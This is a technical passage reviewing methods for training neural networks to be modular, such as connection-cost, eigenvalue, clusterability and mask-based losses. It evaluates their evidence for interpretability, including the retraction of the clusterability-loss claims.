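The table only partly supports Filan and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty makes networks more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffles, with little loss of accuracy. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut, but shuffling the weights lowered it further, so the arrangement of the weights did not cause the drop. With pruning, seven of the ten networks were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffles, but the penalty raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%. In these networks, about 46% of a cluster's connection weight still went to neurons outside the cluster.

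A much simpler method did better. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups. They multiplied the starting weights between groups by 0.6 and those within groups by 4.6, which kept the average size of the weights the same, and then trained the network as usual. On full-size MNIST, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles and 8.88 for networks with ordinary starting weights. Test accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4% with ordinary starting weights.

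The groups existed before training, so some of the low n-cut may be left over from the starting weights. Filan and colleagues did not test whether the groups had separate functions. The method also had little effect on convolutional networks. No pruned convolutional network, large or small, had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions.

### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

The eigenvalue penalty acts on the network's graph as a whole. Brain-Inspired Modular Training, introduced in *Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), gives every neuron a position in space, as in a brain, and penalises each connection separately.

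In the basic version, each layer is a row of evenly spaced neurons of width A, and the rows lie a distance y apart. The length d of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus y. The loss is

total loss = prediction loss + λ (Σ d |w| + y Σ |b|)

where the first sum runs over all weights w and the second over all biases b. With A = 0, every connection has the same length and the penalty reduces to an ordinary L1 penalty. For formulas, Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y = 0.1, so a connection across the full width cost about 20 times as much per unit of weight as one running straight up.

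An L1 penalty depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on which neurons they connect. The distance penalty rewards putting connected neurons near each other, which favours modules but doesn't guarantee them. If every neuron connected only to its nearest neighbours in the next layer, all the connections would be short, but there would be no natural place to divide the network.

Gradient descent can get stuck when a useful neuron is in the wrong place, because gradually moving its function to another position in the layer would raise the loss. Liu and colleagues therefore also swap the positions of neurons. They score each neuron by the total size of its incoming and outgoing weights, take the highest-scoring few in each layer, and for each one make the swap within its layer that most reduces the penalty. Both neurons keep all their connections, so the network computes exactly what it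 did before. Trying every arrangement would take far too long, so they search only these swaps, and only once every 200 training steps.

One of the test problems had four inputs and two unrelated outputs:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

After training, the drawing of the network showed two separate parts, one connecting x₂ and x₄ to the first output and the other connecting x₁ and x₃ to the second. The test loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. Another network was trained to compute the distance between two points, and a single active neuron in its third hidden layer closely tracked the squared distance. Its loss was about 11 times that of an ordinary network, but still only 0.0013.

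The most informative test was modular addition, where "modular" is unrelated to the modules discussed here. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. The trained network looked like a tree with three branches. The representations of the 59 numbers lay on a circle in two branches and formed a bow tie in the third.

Liu and colleagues then removed the branches one at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which branch was removed. They interpret the branches as voters whose combined votes correct errors. But if the branches were independent voters that were usually right, removing one should have reduced accuracy less. The result fits better with three branches that each supply some of the evidence for the same answer. A person could describe the shape of each branch's representation, but that description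 would not identify a separate function for the branch.

With different random starting weights, the network also formed different trees, usually with an odd number of branches. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights left the branches mostly in place but changed the connections from the second hidden layer to the output. Researchers would therefore have to write new labels for every training run.

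Much of the evidence for modules here, including the two-part network, the tree and the odd number of branches, comes from looking at pictures. The pictures include every connection, but the lines for weak weights are too thin to see. Liu and colleagues measured the losses, the effects of removing branches and the match between the single neuron and the squared distance, but they did not report a modularity score such as the n-cut. The pictures are useful for finding candidate modules in a network with a few dozen neurons, but they would probably be hard to use on a network with millions.

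Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer had to infer the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new point. Although the resulting network was very sparse, several neurons carried information about the slope, and none determined it alone.

Later in 2023, Liu, Khona and colleagues extended the method to recurrent networks in *Growing Brains*. They trained networks on a set of cognitive tasks and reported that neurons with similar functions ended up close together and connected to each other.

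### A penalty derived from noise

Brain-Inspired Modular Training draws on one feature of brains: longer connections between neurons use more resources. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) draws on another: biological neurons are noisy, and usually get noisier as they become more active.

One experiment added random noise to each neuron's activity h during training, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, the variance is the same at every level of activity. With α = 1, it grows in proportion to activity, which resembles Poisson noise. With α = 2, the standard deviation grows in proportion to activity. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was trained to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Noise with α = 0 left the inputs mixed together in the hidden layers.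 With α = 1 or 2, each hidden layer divided into four groups of neurons, one per function.

To see why, consider the last layer of the network, which multiplies each hidden neuron's activity hⱼ by weights Wᵢⱼ to produce the outputs. Noise in the hidden neurons adds an expected squared error of

σ² Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, the activity drops out and the formula becomes the familiar L2 penalty, which does not favour keeping inputs separate. With α above zero, a strong connection costs more when it comes from a more active neuron. Qian and colleagues add this sum over all layers to the loss, usually with α = 2, and then train without any noise. This weighted-activity penalty produced the same four groups.

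Their explanation is that a mixed network, such as the earlier one with neurons holding x + y and x − y, has to cancel out the inputs that an output does not need. Noise makes the cancellation inexact, so y adds some error to the answer for x.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because it would apply equally to a purely linear network, where Qian and colleagues found no modules. In a linear network, the two arrangements can incur the same penalty. Storing x and y separately gives x² + y², and storing their sum and difference gives ½(x + y)² + ½(x − y)², which is also x² + y². The nonlinear function inside each neuron must therefore make the network favour separate storage. Leaky ReLU, which passes positive sums unchanged and shrinks negative ones, produced modules, while two functions that level off for large inputs produced weaker ones.

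The penalty also worked when the inputs did not match the task's natural parts. In one test, Qian and colleagues required the network to mix two of the four inputs before applying the functions. The first layer formed three groups, one of which handled both mixed inputs, and the later layers formed four. When the task required mixing after the functions instead, the network kept four groups until its final layer. This is encouraging because the penalty lined up the computations with whole neurons, whereas the earlier finding was that separate computations may lie along mixtures of neurons.

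The main obstacle is the amount of data required. To learn that an output doesn't depend on a certain input, the network needs examples that are close together but differ in that input. Qian and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D × mᴰ, where D is the number of independent inputs and m depends on how finely the data must cover each one. They also found exponential growth in their experiments. If m were 10, going from four inputs to eight would multiply the number of examples by 20,000.

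### Generalisation with modules already in place

Qian and colleagues also asked what a modular network gains once it has its modules. The task had two inputs and one output, a bell-shaped hill centred on zero:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

The training examples came only from the two quarters of a disc where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign, and the test examples came from the other two. The modular network sent the inputs through separate groups of neurons before combining them. A second network was fully connected, and a third had the same bottleneck as the modular network but mixed the inputs before it.

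The modular network usually did as well on the new quarters as on the old ones, while the other networks did much worse. Its two groups had learned to square their inputs, up to a constant factor and shift, so in this case a module's function could be described in one sentence.

But Qian and colleagues wired these modules by hand and trained all three networks with ordinary weight decay, which shrinks weights. The experiment does not show that networks made modular by the weighted-activity penalty generalise in the same way.

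The modular network also failed on the hill in about two or three of every 20 runs. Qian and colleagues found that in these failures each group squares its input but keeps the sign, and the rest of the network ignores the sign of the total. This gives the right answer when the inputs have the same sign, but when the signs differ the squares cancel, producing a ridge where the hill should slope away. The failed solution and the intended one both fit the training data perfectly, like the two agents in the red-door maze. Modular wiring made the intended solution more likely but did not guarantee it, though a person who read what the two groups computed could tell which solution the network had learned.

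### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the researcher chooses | Extra computation | Largest network tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution with a connection cost | form of the cost, how often it counts, positions of inputs and outputs | placing neurons to minimise the cost | 26 neurons, in a test on logic functions |
| Eigenvalue penalty | which eigenvalues to penalise, strength | eigenvectors of the whole network during training | three hidden layers of 64 neurons |
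| Clusterable starting weights | number of groups, strength | one adjustment before training | VGG-16, without success; four layers of 256 neurons, with success |
| Brain-Inspired Modular Training | layout of neurons, strength over time, swapping schedule | a weighted sum, plus occasional swaps | MNIST classifier and two-layer transformer |
| Weighted-activity penalty | strength, α, type of neuron | a sum over weights and activity | small networks, 32 neurons per hidden layer in the main tests |

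Only the clusterable starting weights require the researcher to decide which neurons belong together. The size of the eigenvalue penalty's downside is uncertain, since Filan and colleagues discovered just before publication that a coding problem had caused much of it.

A simpler explanation for some of these results is that the penalties make networks sparse, and sparse networks tend to be modular. The evolutionary experiments support this, since penalising the number of connections worked about as well as penalising their length. Filan and colleagues tested the idea in pruned networks by shuffling only the nonzero weights. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones but less so than the trained networks. Clusterability therefore depends on both which connections survive and how strong they are.

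The L1 penalty, the standard way to make a network sparse, had mixed effects. It made the pruned MNIST networks far less clusterable than their shuffled versions. But on a task where the network had to compute 512 polynomials from eight shared terms, L1 with pruning gave an n-cut of 6.67, compared with 8.47 for the shuffled versions and 8.01 for pruning alone, though the test loss was eight times as high.

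The comparison between Brain-Inspired Modular Training and L1 rests mainly on one small problem, in which the L1 network looked sparse but not modular. Qian and colleagues compared penalties more systematically and found that L1 produced sparse connections without stable groups, while L2 produced neither. Dropout did produce modules in their network, which fits its effect on clusterability in earlier experiments and suggests that modules don't come simply from pressure towards fewer connections. Qian and colleagues ran these comparisons on a task they had built from four independent parts.

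None of these experiments used a language model. Liu and colleagues end by asking whether further training with their penalty could make a language model more interpretable. Riggs and Gurkenglas had asked a similar question about GPT-2 three years earlier.

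## The clusterability loss and what its experiments found

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, introduced a modularity loss for small image classifiers. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, changed the formula and applied it to language models, including GPT-2. They call it the clusterability loss. Computing it takes one pass over a layer's weights, so it is practical for much larger networks than the eigenvalue penalty is.

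### The measure C

The researcher first divides a layer's inputs into k groups and its outputs into k groups. The first group of inputs and the first group of outputs form one module, the second groups form another, and so on. The measure C is the share of the layer's squared weights that lies inside modules:

C = (sum of w² over weights inside modules) / (sum of w² over all weights)

If no weight runs from one module to another, C is 1. If the k modules are equal in size and have no bearing on where the large weights are, C is about 1/k. Training then minimises

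total loss = task loss − λC

with one C for each layer that the researcher wants to make modular.

The 2024 formula used the weights without squaring them. Positive and negative weights could cancel, so a module with weights 2 and −2 would have counted as empty. Squaring prevents this, and also penalises one large connection between modules more than several small ones with the same total.

For example, a layer with four inputs and four outputs might be divided into two modules, each with two inputs and two outputs. Eight of its 16 weights are then inside modules, and the other eight connect one module to the other. If every inside weight is 2 and every cross weight is 1, the inside weights contribute 8 × 2² = 32 to the sum of squares and the cross weights contribute 8, so C is 32/40 = 0.8.

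Let T be the sum of all the squares, here 40. Differentiating C with respect to a single weight w gives

inside weight: ∂C/∂w = 2w(1 − C)/T = 2 × 2 × 0.2/40 = 0.02

cross weight: ∂C/∂w = −2wC/T = −2 × 1 × 0.8/40 = −0.04

Since the loss subtracts C, gradient descent makes the weights inside modules grow and the weights between modules shrink. In this example, the cross weights shrink twice as fast as the inside weights grow. An L1 or L2 penalty would shrink all 16 weights. A small step on C leaves the sum of squared weights almost unchanged, because the growth inside the modules offsets the shrinkage between them.

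The pressure on a cross weight is proportional to its size, so it fades as the weight approaches zero. A high C can therefore leave many small connections in place. The image classifiers had a layer with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and four modules, which puts 1,024 weights inside modules and 3,072 across. If C is 0.99, all the inside weights are the same size, and all the cross weights share a smaller size, then each cross weight is about 6% as large as an inside weight. Because there are three times as many cross weights, they make up about 15% of the layer's total absolute weight, the quantity the n-cut uses.

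### Raising C without separating the modules

Because C is a ratio, it can rise while the coupling between modules stays the same. Doubling the inside weights in the example to 4 raises C to 128/136, or 0.94. The signals between modules are now weaker relative to those within them, but the eight cross connections have not changed.

Like the eigenvalues, C can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't, because rescaling can make the weights into a neuron larger and the weights out of it smaller. This works for ReLU neurons, which output their input sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

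Suppose that one of the four output neurons in the example has no cross weights. The layer then has C = 32/38, or 0.84. Rescaling that neuron by ten increases its two inside weights from 2 to 20 and raises C to 824/830, or 0.99. The network still computes the same function, and the six remaining cross weights are unchanged.

If the loss also covers the next layer, the smaller outgoing weights may lower C there. Weight decay would also discourage very large weights. If the loss covers a single layer and nothing restrains the weights, training can raise C this way without an offsetting penalty. The definition of C includes no correction like the one Filan and colleagues built into the eigenvalue penalty, but one could apply that correction to two networks before comparing their C.

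### Ordinary networks are close to chance

Golechha and colleagues first measured C in networks trained without the loss. They adapted spectral clustering to work on one layer at a time. One version groups neurons by their weights, and another by the similarity of the weights' gradients during training, on the idea that weights which change together probably belong to the same circuit.

With two groups, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance, and C fell with more groups. Golechha and colleagues found similar results in Pythia-70m, a small language model. Its C was 0.60 with two groups and 0.24 with four, where chance is 0.25.

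This is consistent with the finding that trained networks are often more clusterable than their shuffled copies, because that difference was usually small and C measures how separate the groups are in absolute terms.

The scores below chance are odd for a method that searches for good groups. The published algorithm groups the inputs and the outputs in separate k-means runs and has no step for matching input groups to output groups. If the code also lacked this step, mismatched pairs may explain some of the low scores, and ordinary networks may be somewhat more clusterable than they appear here.

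### Training with the loss

For training, Golechha and colleagues eventually stopped searching for clusters and put neighbouring neurons in the same group. This loses nothing in a new network, because its neurons are interchangeable until training begins. Starting from clusters found by the gradient method gave a slightly higher C at first, but the advantage disappeared during training.

In 2024, Golechha and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for one pass through the data. They then divided a layer into four modules and trained for ten more passes with the clusterability loss. The networks reached a clusterability of 0.99 and performed about as well as the originals.

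The 2025 experiments included modular addition, this time with remainders after division by 113. A one-layer transformer solved the task completely, and C reached 1 in every component that Golechha and colleagues trained for modularity. The network's representations of the numbers had much the same mix of frequencies as those in ordinary transformers trained on the task, which suggests it had learned the same algorithm.

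Some part of the network must still have mixed the groups. If every layer, including the one that turns numbers into vectors, were divided into the same groups, two numbers in different groups could never affect the same output, and the network could not add them. Several components can therefore each have a C of 1 without the whole network consisting of separate parts.

Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They applied the loss to the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Each MLP layer has an input matrix and an output matrix, and Golechha and colleagues trained each matrix until C stopped rising or performance began to fall. The input matrices reached a higher C than the output matrices, except in the first layer. They then made all the input matrices modular at the same time.

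Pythia-70m became highly modular after two passes through the fine-tuning data:

| Number of modules | C expected by chance | C before fine-tuning | C after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

These figures partly answer the question Riggs and Gurkenglas asked about GPT-2, since fine-tuning can evidently impose this structure on an existing language model. They do not show how well Pythia still predicts text, because C does not measure this. Unlike a new network, a pretrained model already has computations that cross the boundaries of any arbitrary grouping, so fine-tuning has to move or replace them.

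### The claim that modules specialise

In both the 2024 paper and the February 2025 version, Golechha and colleagues reported that the modules had specialised. To test whether a module was sufficient to recognise a class of image, they switched off the other three, and to test whether it was necessary, they switched off only that module.

On CIFAR-10, one module was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. A third did well on ships and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because all three have a pointed front.

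The network recognised every class with more than 95% accuracy before anything was switched off. That is surprisingly high for a network with one convolutional layer. In the experiments by Filan and colleagues, VGG-16, a much deeper network, classified 86% to 91% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. The 95% figure probably refers to training images, in which case the tests partly show how memorised examples are divided among the modules.

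A more serious problem was that the early versions had no comparable test of an ordinary network. Removing a quarter of the neurons in any layer will usually hurt some classes more than others. To show that the loss caused specialisation, Golechha and colleagues needed to divide an ordinary network into the same four groups and find that those groups were less specialised.

Golechha and colleagues compared modular and ordinary versions of GPT-2, but the result is hard to interpret as specialisation. For each prediction that the intact model got right, they turned off all but one of the four modules at a time and counted how many modules could not make the prediction alone. No single module was enough for about 30% of these predictions in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model. They concluded that most predictions in the modular model needed only one or two modules.

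By their definition, however, a count of one means that each of the other three modules was sufficient alone. Many predictions in the modular model had this count, so for those predictions the three modules were redundant rather than specialised. Transformers also add each layer's output to a running total that bypasses the layer, so a model can often predict correctly with most of a layer missing. Switching off all four modules would show how many of these predictions needed the layer at all.

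In July 2025, Golechha and colleagues published a third version, *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, and dropped the claim that modularity aids interpretability. This version covers GPT-2 and Google's Gemma language models, and adds the missing comparisons with models trained without the loss. The modules were no more specialised than the same groups of neurons in those models. On 26 July, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper.

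An independent test supports the same conclusion. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) used the loss as a baseline and found that the most active module carried only slightly more information about an image's class than in an ordinary network (0.049 against 0.036 on the paper's information measure). The paper's ablation results were more mixed.

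### Smaller circuits

The July 2025 version still includes the other main claim, that on CIFAR-10 the circuits in the ordinary network were on average 61.25% larger than those in the modular network. Golechha and colleagues define effective circuit size as the share of a network's parameters left after they prune every connection that does not help the network recognise a particular class.

The figure is the unweighted average of ten percentages, one per class, which range from 33% to 90%. Equivalently, the modular network's circuits were a little over a third smaller. On MNIST the differences ranged from 8% to 68% and averaged about 38%.

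All 20 percentages are identical in the 2024 paper and the February 2025 version, even though the two give different formulas for the loss and find the modules differently. The 2024 paper uses spectral clustering, while the later version groups neighbouring neurons. The later version therefore seems to repeat the original results rather than confirm them with new measurements.

The circuits may also be smaller simply because training pushed the weights between modules towards zero, even if the remaining weights were no better organised. The CIFAR-10 network has roughly 270,000 weights, of which 3,072 run between modules in the modular layer. That is only about 1% of the network, but each circuit also contained about 1% of the network or less. A useful control would be an ordinary network with the same number of weights removed from the same layer, chosen without regard to modules.

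Pruning does not necessarily find the smallest circuit either. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied a simple version of the problem, which is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on one given input. They proved that this is NP-hard using cliques, which are sets of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. For any graph, they construct a four-layer network that has such a circuit, with u = k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, exactly when the graph has a clique of k points. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly, which nobody knows how to do. They also show that useful approximations are hard to guarantee.

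They measure circuits in neurons, whereas Golechha and colleagues use weights, and a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy for a particular network. Still, a pruned circuit only gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit. The modular network may have smaller circuits, or its many weak connections may make it easier to prune.

### Whether less capacity makes a network more readable

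Golechha and colleagues also give two mathematical reasons to expect modular networks to be simpler. One concerns the number of regions in which a ReLU network behaves like a linear function. Each neuron is either on or off, and the network stays linear as long as none of them switches. A layer with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Golechha and colleagues argue that dividing the layer into modules replaces this number with the sum of the modules' counts, so 64 neurons in four equal modules would have 4 × 2¹⁶ patterns instead of 2⁶⁴.

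This is a mistake because the modules operate at the same time and any pattern in one can occur with any pattern in another, so the counts multiply. For example, three neurons that each read a different input and switch on when it is positive are three modules with two patterns each. Adding the counts gives six, but the network has eight regions, one for each combination of positive and negative inputs.

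Modularity does reduce the number of regions, but by much less. Four neurons that each read both of two inputs can divide the plane into up to 11 regions with four lines. If two neurons read only the first input and two read only the second, each pair divides its input into three intervals, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 regions.

The second argument concerns superposition, in which a network represents extra features by using directions that are nearly at right angles. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that it has room for at least e^(ε²n/8) that are nearly so, where ε is the permitted error. Golechha and colleagues leave out the constants and compare e⁶⁴ for a whole layer of 64 neurons with 4 × e¹⁶ for four modules of 16 neurons each, which looks like an enormous reduction.

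The constants matter at this size. With ε = 0.5, the lemma guarantees room for about seven directions in the whole layer and between six and seven in the four modules together, although 64 exactly orthogonal directions fit in either case. For layers with thousands of neurons, the lemma guarantees far more directions in the whole layer than in the modules together, but these figures are only lower bounds. The argument also assumes that each feature stays within one module. If the next layer reads from all the modules, a feature can be a direction that spans several of them.

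Even if modular networks do have less capacity, this makes them more readable only if training drops features they did not need. If the task requires as many features as before, the network has to fit them into less space, which gives it more reason to use superposition and so makes it harder to read. Golechha and colleagues suggest that modularity would reduce the search space for sparse autoencoders, tools that look for interpretable directions in a network's activity, but they leave training these autoencoders on modular networks to future work.

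### Separate structure without separate function

A network can have a C of 1 without any specialisation. For example, it could consist of two copies of the same image classifier that both receive every image and have their outputs averaged. No connection runs between the copies, so they are structurally perfect modules, but they do exactly the same job. The clusterability loss has no term that rewards specialisation over this duplication.

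*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, by Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman, examines what else is needed. Their networks had two recurrent modules, each with 25 neurons in the main experiment. Each module received one of two handwritten digits. The network had to report one of the digits, and which one depended on whether their sum was odd or even. Ideally, each module would recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd.

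Béna and Goodman controlled the fraction p of possible connections between the modules that existed. Newman's modularity for such a network is

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

and its maximum is 0.5. They measured specialisation in three ways: how well a newly trained classifier could read each digit from each module's activity, how much removing a module hurt the recognition of each digit, and how similar a module's activity was for different examples that shared a digit.

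By all three measures, the modules were only weakly specialised even when Q was above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections remained. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. If all the connections were equally strong, C, the share of squared weight inside modules, would be 1/(1 + p) = 0.9. With 69 connections, the modules could still exchange far more than the one bit they needed, and training did not discourage this.

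The main experiment favoured specialisation, because each module had its own input. When Béna and Goodman gave both digits to both modules, specialisation fell substantially. It then depended mostly on module size, and appeared when each module had too few neurons to recognise both digits.

This probably explains much of the result for the clusterability loss. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, the modular layer comes after a layer whose neurons each combine information from the whole image, and the output layer reads from all four modules. Each module can therefore still receive information about every class and contribute to every decision, even when the connections between modules in one layer are removed.

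Specialisation also depends on the data. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits equal more often than chance, so that one helped to predict the other, the modules specialised less. They specialised more when they received letters from two different sets. Most features in natural images and text are correlated to some extent, which makes modules less likely to specialise cleanly.

Béna and Goodman found that modules generally specialised more when there were fewer neurons or fewer connections between modules. This gives the argument from capacity some support, but only when a module is too small to do the whole task alone. In a layer of 64 neurons that separates ten classes, each group of 16 may still have enough capacity to help with all ten.

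A module's function can also change while the network is running. In one set of experiments, the modules were specialised until they began to communicate. Specialisation then dropped at once if they had many connections. When noise kept changing the images, specialisation continued to fall because each module kept receiving useful information about the other's input. In networks where each module had its own output and the more confident one decided the answer, one module often determined the answer while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman say this is arguably also a division of labour, but their measures did not detect it because they covered only specialisation in one digit.

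## Loss terms on which neurons each input uses

A connection carries a signal only when the neuron it starts from is active. If one group of neurons is active for some inputs and a second group for the rest, strong connections between the groups have no effect, and researchers could study each group using only the inputs that activate it. The n-cut and the measure C would not detect this division, because they depend only on the weights. Some loss terms therefore control which neurons are active for each input, without constraining the weights directly.

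### Cohesion and coupling between masks

*Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is the most literal attempt to turn software engineering's two criteria into a loss. The aim was to make parts of image classifiers reusable. Someone who only needs to tell cats from trucks could take just the cat and truck modules from a ten-class network.

The networks are convolutional, and their modules are made of whole kernels. A kernel is a small filter that moves across the image and responds wherever its pattern appears. Each module contains the kernels that the network uses for one class, so two modules can share kernels.

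Qi and colleagues determine which kernels an image uses by attaching a mask generator to each convolutional layer. The generator is a small extra layer trained with the rest of the network. It takes the average of each channel of the convolutional layer's input and outputs one number per kernel, at least 0 and less than 1. The network multiplies each kernel's output by its number, so a zero switches that kernel off for that image. The full list of numbers is the image's mask.

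Qi and colleagues define cohesion as the average overlap between the kernel sets of two images from the same class, and coupling as the overlap between two modules. They measure overlap as the number of kernels in both sets divided by the number in either. Like the n-cut, this does not change smoothly, so the losses use the cosine similarity of the masks instead:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

cohesion loss = 1 − average of cos(a, b) over pairs of images from the same class

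coupling loss = average of cos(a, b) over pairs of images from different classes

total loss = task loss + α × cohesion loss + β × coupling loss

For masks, the cosine is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have no kernel in common.

Suppose a layer has four kernels. Two cat images have the masks (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and a truck image has (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). Each mask has length 1, so the cosine of two masks is their dot product. The two cats have a cosine of 0.96, which gives a cohesion loss of 0.04. The truck's cosines with the cats are 0.36 and 0.48, which average to a coupling loss of 0.42. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the values that Qi and colleagues used for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the two terms add 0.65 to the loss. The coupling term accounts for 0.63 of this, and it would be zero if the truck image did not use the second kernel, the only one that both classes use.

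Unlike the clusterability loss, the coupling loss's push toward zero does not weaken as a number shrinks. In the example, the push on the truck's second number gets stronger as that number approaches zero, so masks can end up with exact zeros.

After training, Qi and colleagues discard the mask generators. Each class's module consists of the kernels that were on for more than 90% of that class's training images.

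The software terms fit only loosely, because this loss penalises two modules for sharing parts, not for depending on each other. Programmers usually consider a shared subroutine good design. Cats and trucks both have edges, so a network that had to detect edges separately for each class would waste much of its capacity.

### Results and a re-test

The results were good by the standards of 2023. Qi and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Average accuracy fell by 1.13 percentage points, from 92.66% to 91.53%, and the average module kept 14.58% of the kernels. With CNNSplitter, an earlier method that finds modules in a network after training, accuracy fell by 2.89 points and the average module kept 56.76% of the kernels. When Qi and colleagues applied modular training to VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 1.05 points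 on average and the average module kept 20.52% of the kernels. Modular training took about twice as long as ordinary training.

Cohesion was high, at 0.94, but it is also high in ordinary networks, because they use most of their kernels for every image. The cohesion loss was still necessary, because without it cohesion dropped as coupling fell.

Before testing a combination of modules, Qi and colleagues added a new output layer and fine-tuned the result for a few passes through the data. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) skipped this step in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*. When they combined VGG-16 modules to recognise between two and ten of the CIFAR-10 classes, average accuracy was 47.9%, against 95.2% for ordinary networks on the same tasks. The modules evidently did not work well without that step, perhaps partly because discarding the mask generators also removes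 the fractional scaling that later layers had adapted to.

The method did badly on harder problems even with the networks intact. Across three architectures and five data sets, Ngo and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 83.9% for standard training. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 lost only about two points, much as in the original experiments. The large losses came from data sets with 100 classes and from MobileNet, a smaller network. Ngo and colleagues, who were comparing the method with their own, ran it with its default settings. MobileNet's accuracy on house numbers averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 35 points, so some runs probably failed to train at all, and better settings might have prevented that.

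### Later versions with labels

Ngo and colleagues propose applying the same two losses directly to the neurons' activity, without masks. They add a third loss, the average size of that activity, which pushes weakly active neurons to zero. The method works for both fully connected and convolutional layers. Accuracy averaged 83.7%, almost the same as with standard training, and the modules worked in combination without fine-tuning.

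To show how separate the modules are, the table gives the share of the network's weights in an average module and the share that two modules have in common. The ImageNet figures are for 100 randomly chosen classes.

| Network | Data | Weights in one module | Weights common to two modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
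| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| MobileNet | ImageNet | 84.3% | 79.8% |

Even in the best case, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, two modules share about half of their weights. They share more than 99% in the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in the last three, so the network has a common trunk with separate branches. On ImageNet, the VGG-16 modules are small but share nearly 90% of their weights, and each ResNet-18 module is almost the whole network. Modules like these preserve accuracy trivially, so Lee and colleagues also limit overlap.

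*NeMo* (Bi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2023 method to transformers. It assigns individual neurons to modules and uses a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of one class together and pushes different classes apart. The paper reports tests on two transformers and four convolutional networks, all classifiers, in which the modules were 58.10% smaller and 1.72% more accurate than those of earlier methods of this kind.

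All of these losses need class labels to determine which pairs of images belong together. This is fine for reuse but a serious limitation for interpretability, because the method groups a network's parts by the classes the researcher supplies, so it cannot discover a function that nobody named. For example, if a network recognises ships partly by the water around them, the kernels that respond to water would become part of the ship module, and the module's name would not show that it includes them.

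Language models have no fixed list of classes, so *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) uses labels for kinds of training text, such as code, law and biomedicine. It divides a model's weights into small groups, such as those of one attention head, and compares the gradients that each kind of text produces for each group. If the gradients point in similar directions, the group moves towards a shared module. If one kind of text produces a large gradient unlike the others, the group moves towards that kind's own module, which then learns mostly from that text. All modules remain active for every input, so the method controls which text trains each part of the model, not which parts each text uses.

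Meng and colleagues object that the earlier losses discourage useful sharing, and one of their experiments supports this. A model with 160 million parameters learned six artificial tasks, such as copying and addition. It gave exactly the right answer 97.61% of the time with the shared module and 95.56% without it. They also trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, so this kind of training is feasible at a scale the weight penalties have not reached. But someone still has to list the domains in advance.

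### Competition without labels

In August 2026, Rossigneux and Haroun published a loss that does without such a list. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules, divides a layer into K blocks of neurons and lets only one block, the most active, respond to each image. The energy of module k is the overall size of its activity:

Eₖ(x) = |hₖ(x)|

where hₖ(x) is the list of its neurons' activities for image x, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. A softmax turns the energies into probabilities:

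qₖ(x) = exp(Eₖ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Eⱼ(x)/τ)

The loss uses entropy, H(q) = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ, which is zero when one module has all the probability and ln K when all K modules have equal probability.

routing loss = average of H(q(x)) over images − H(average of q(x) over images)

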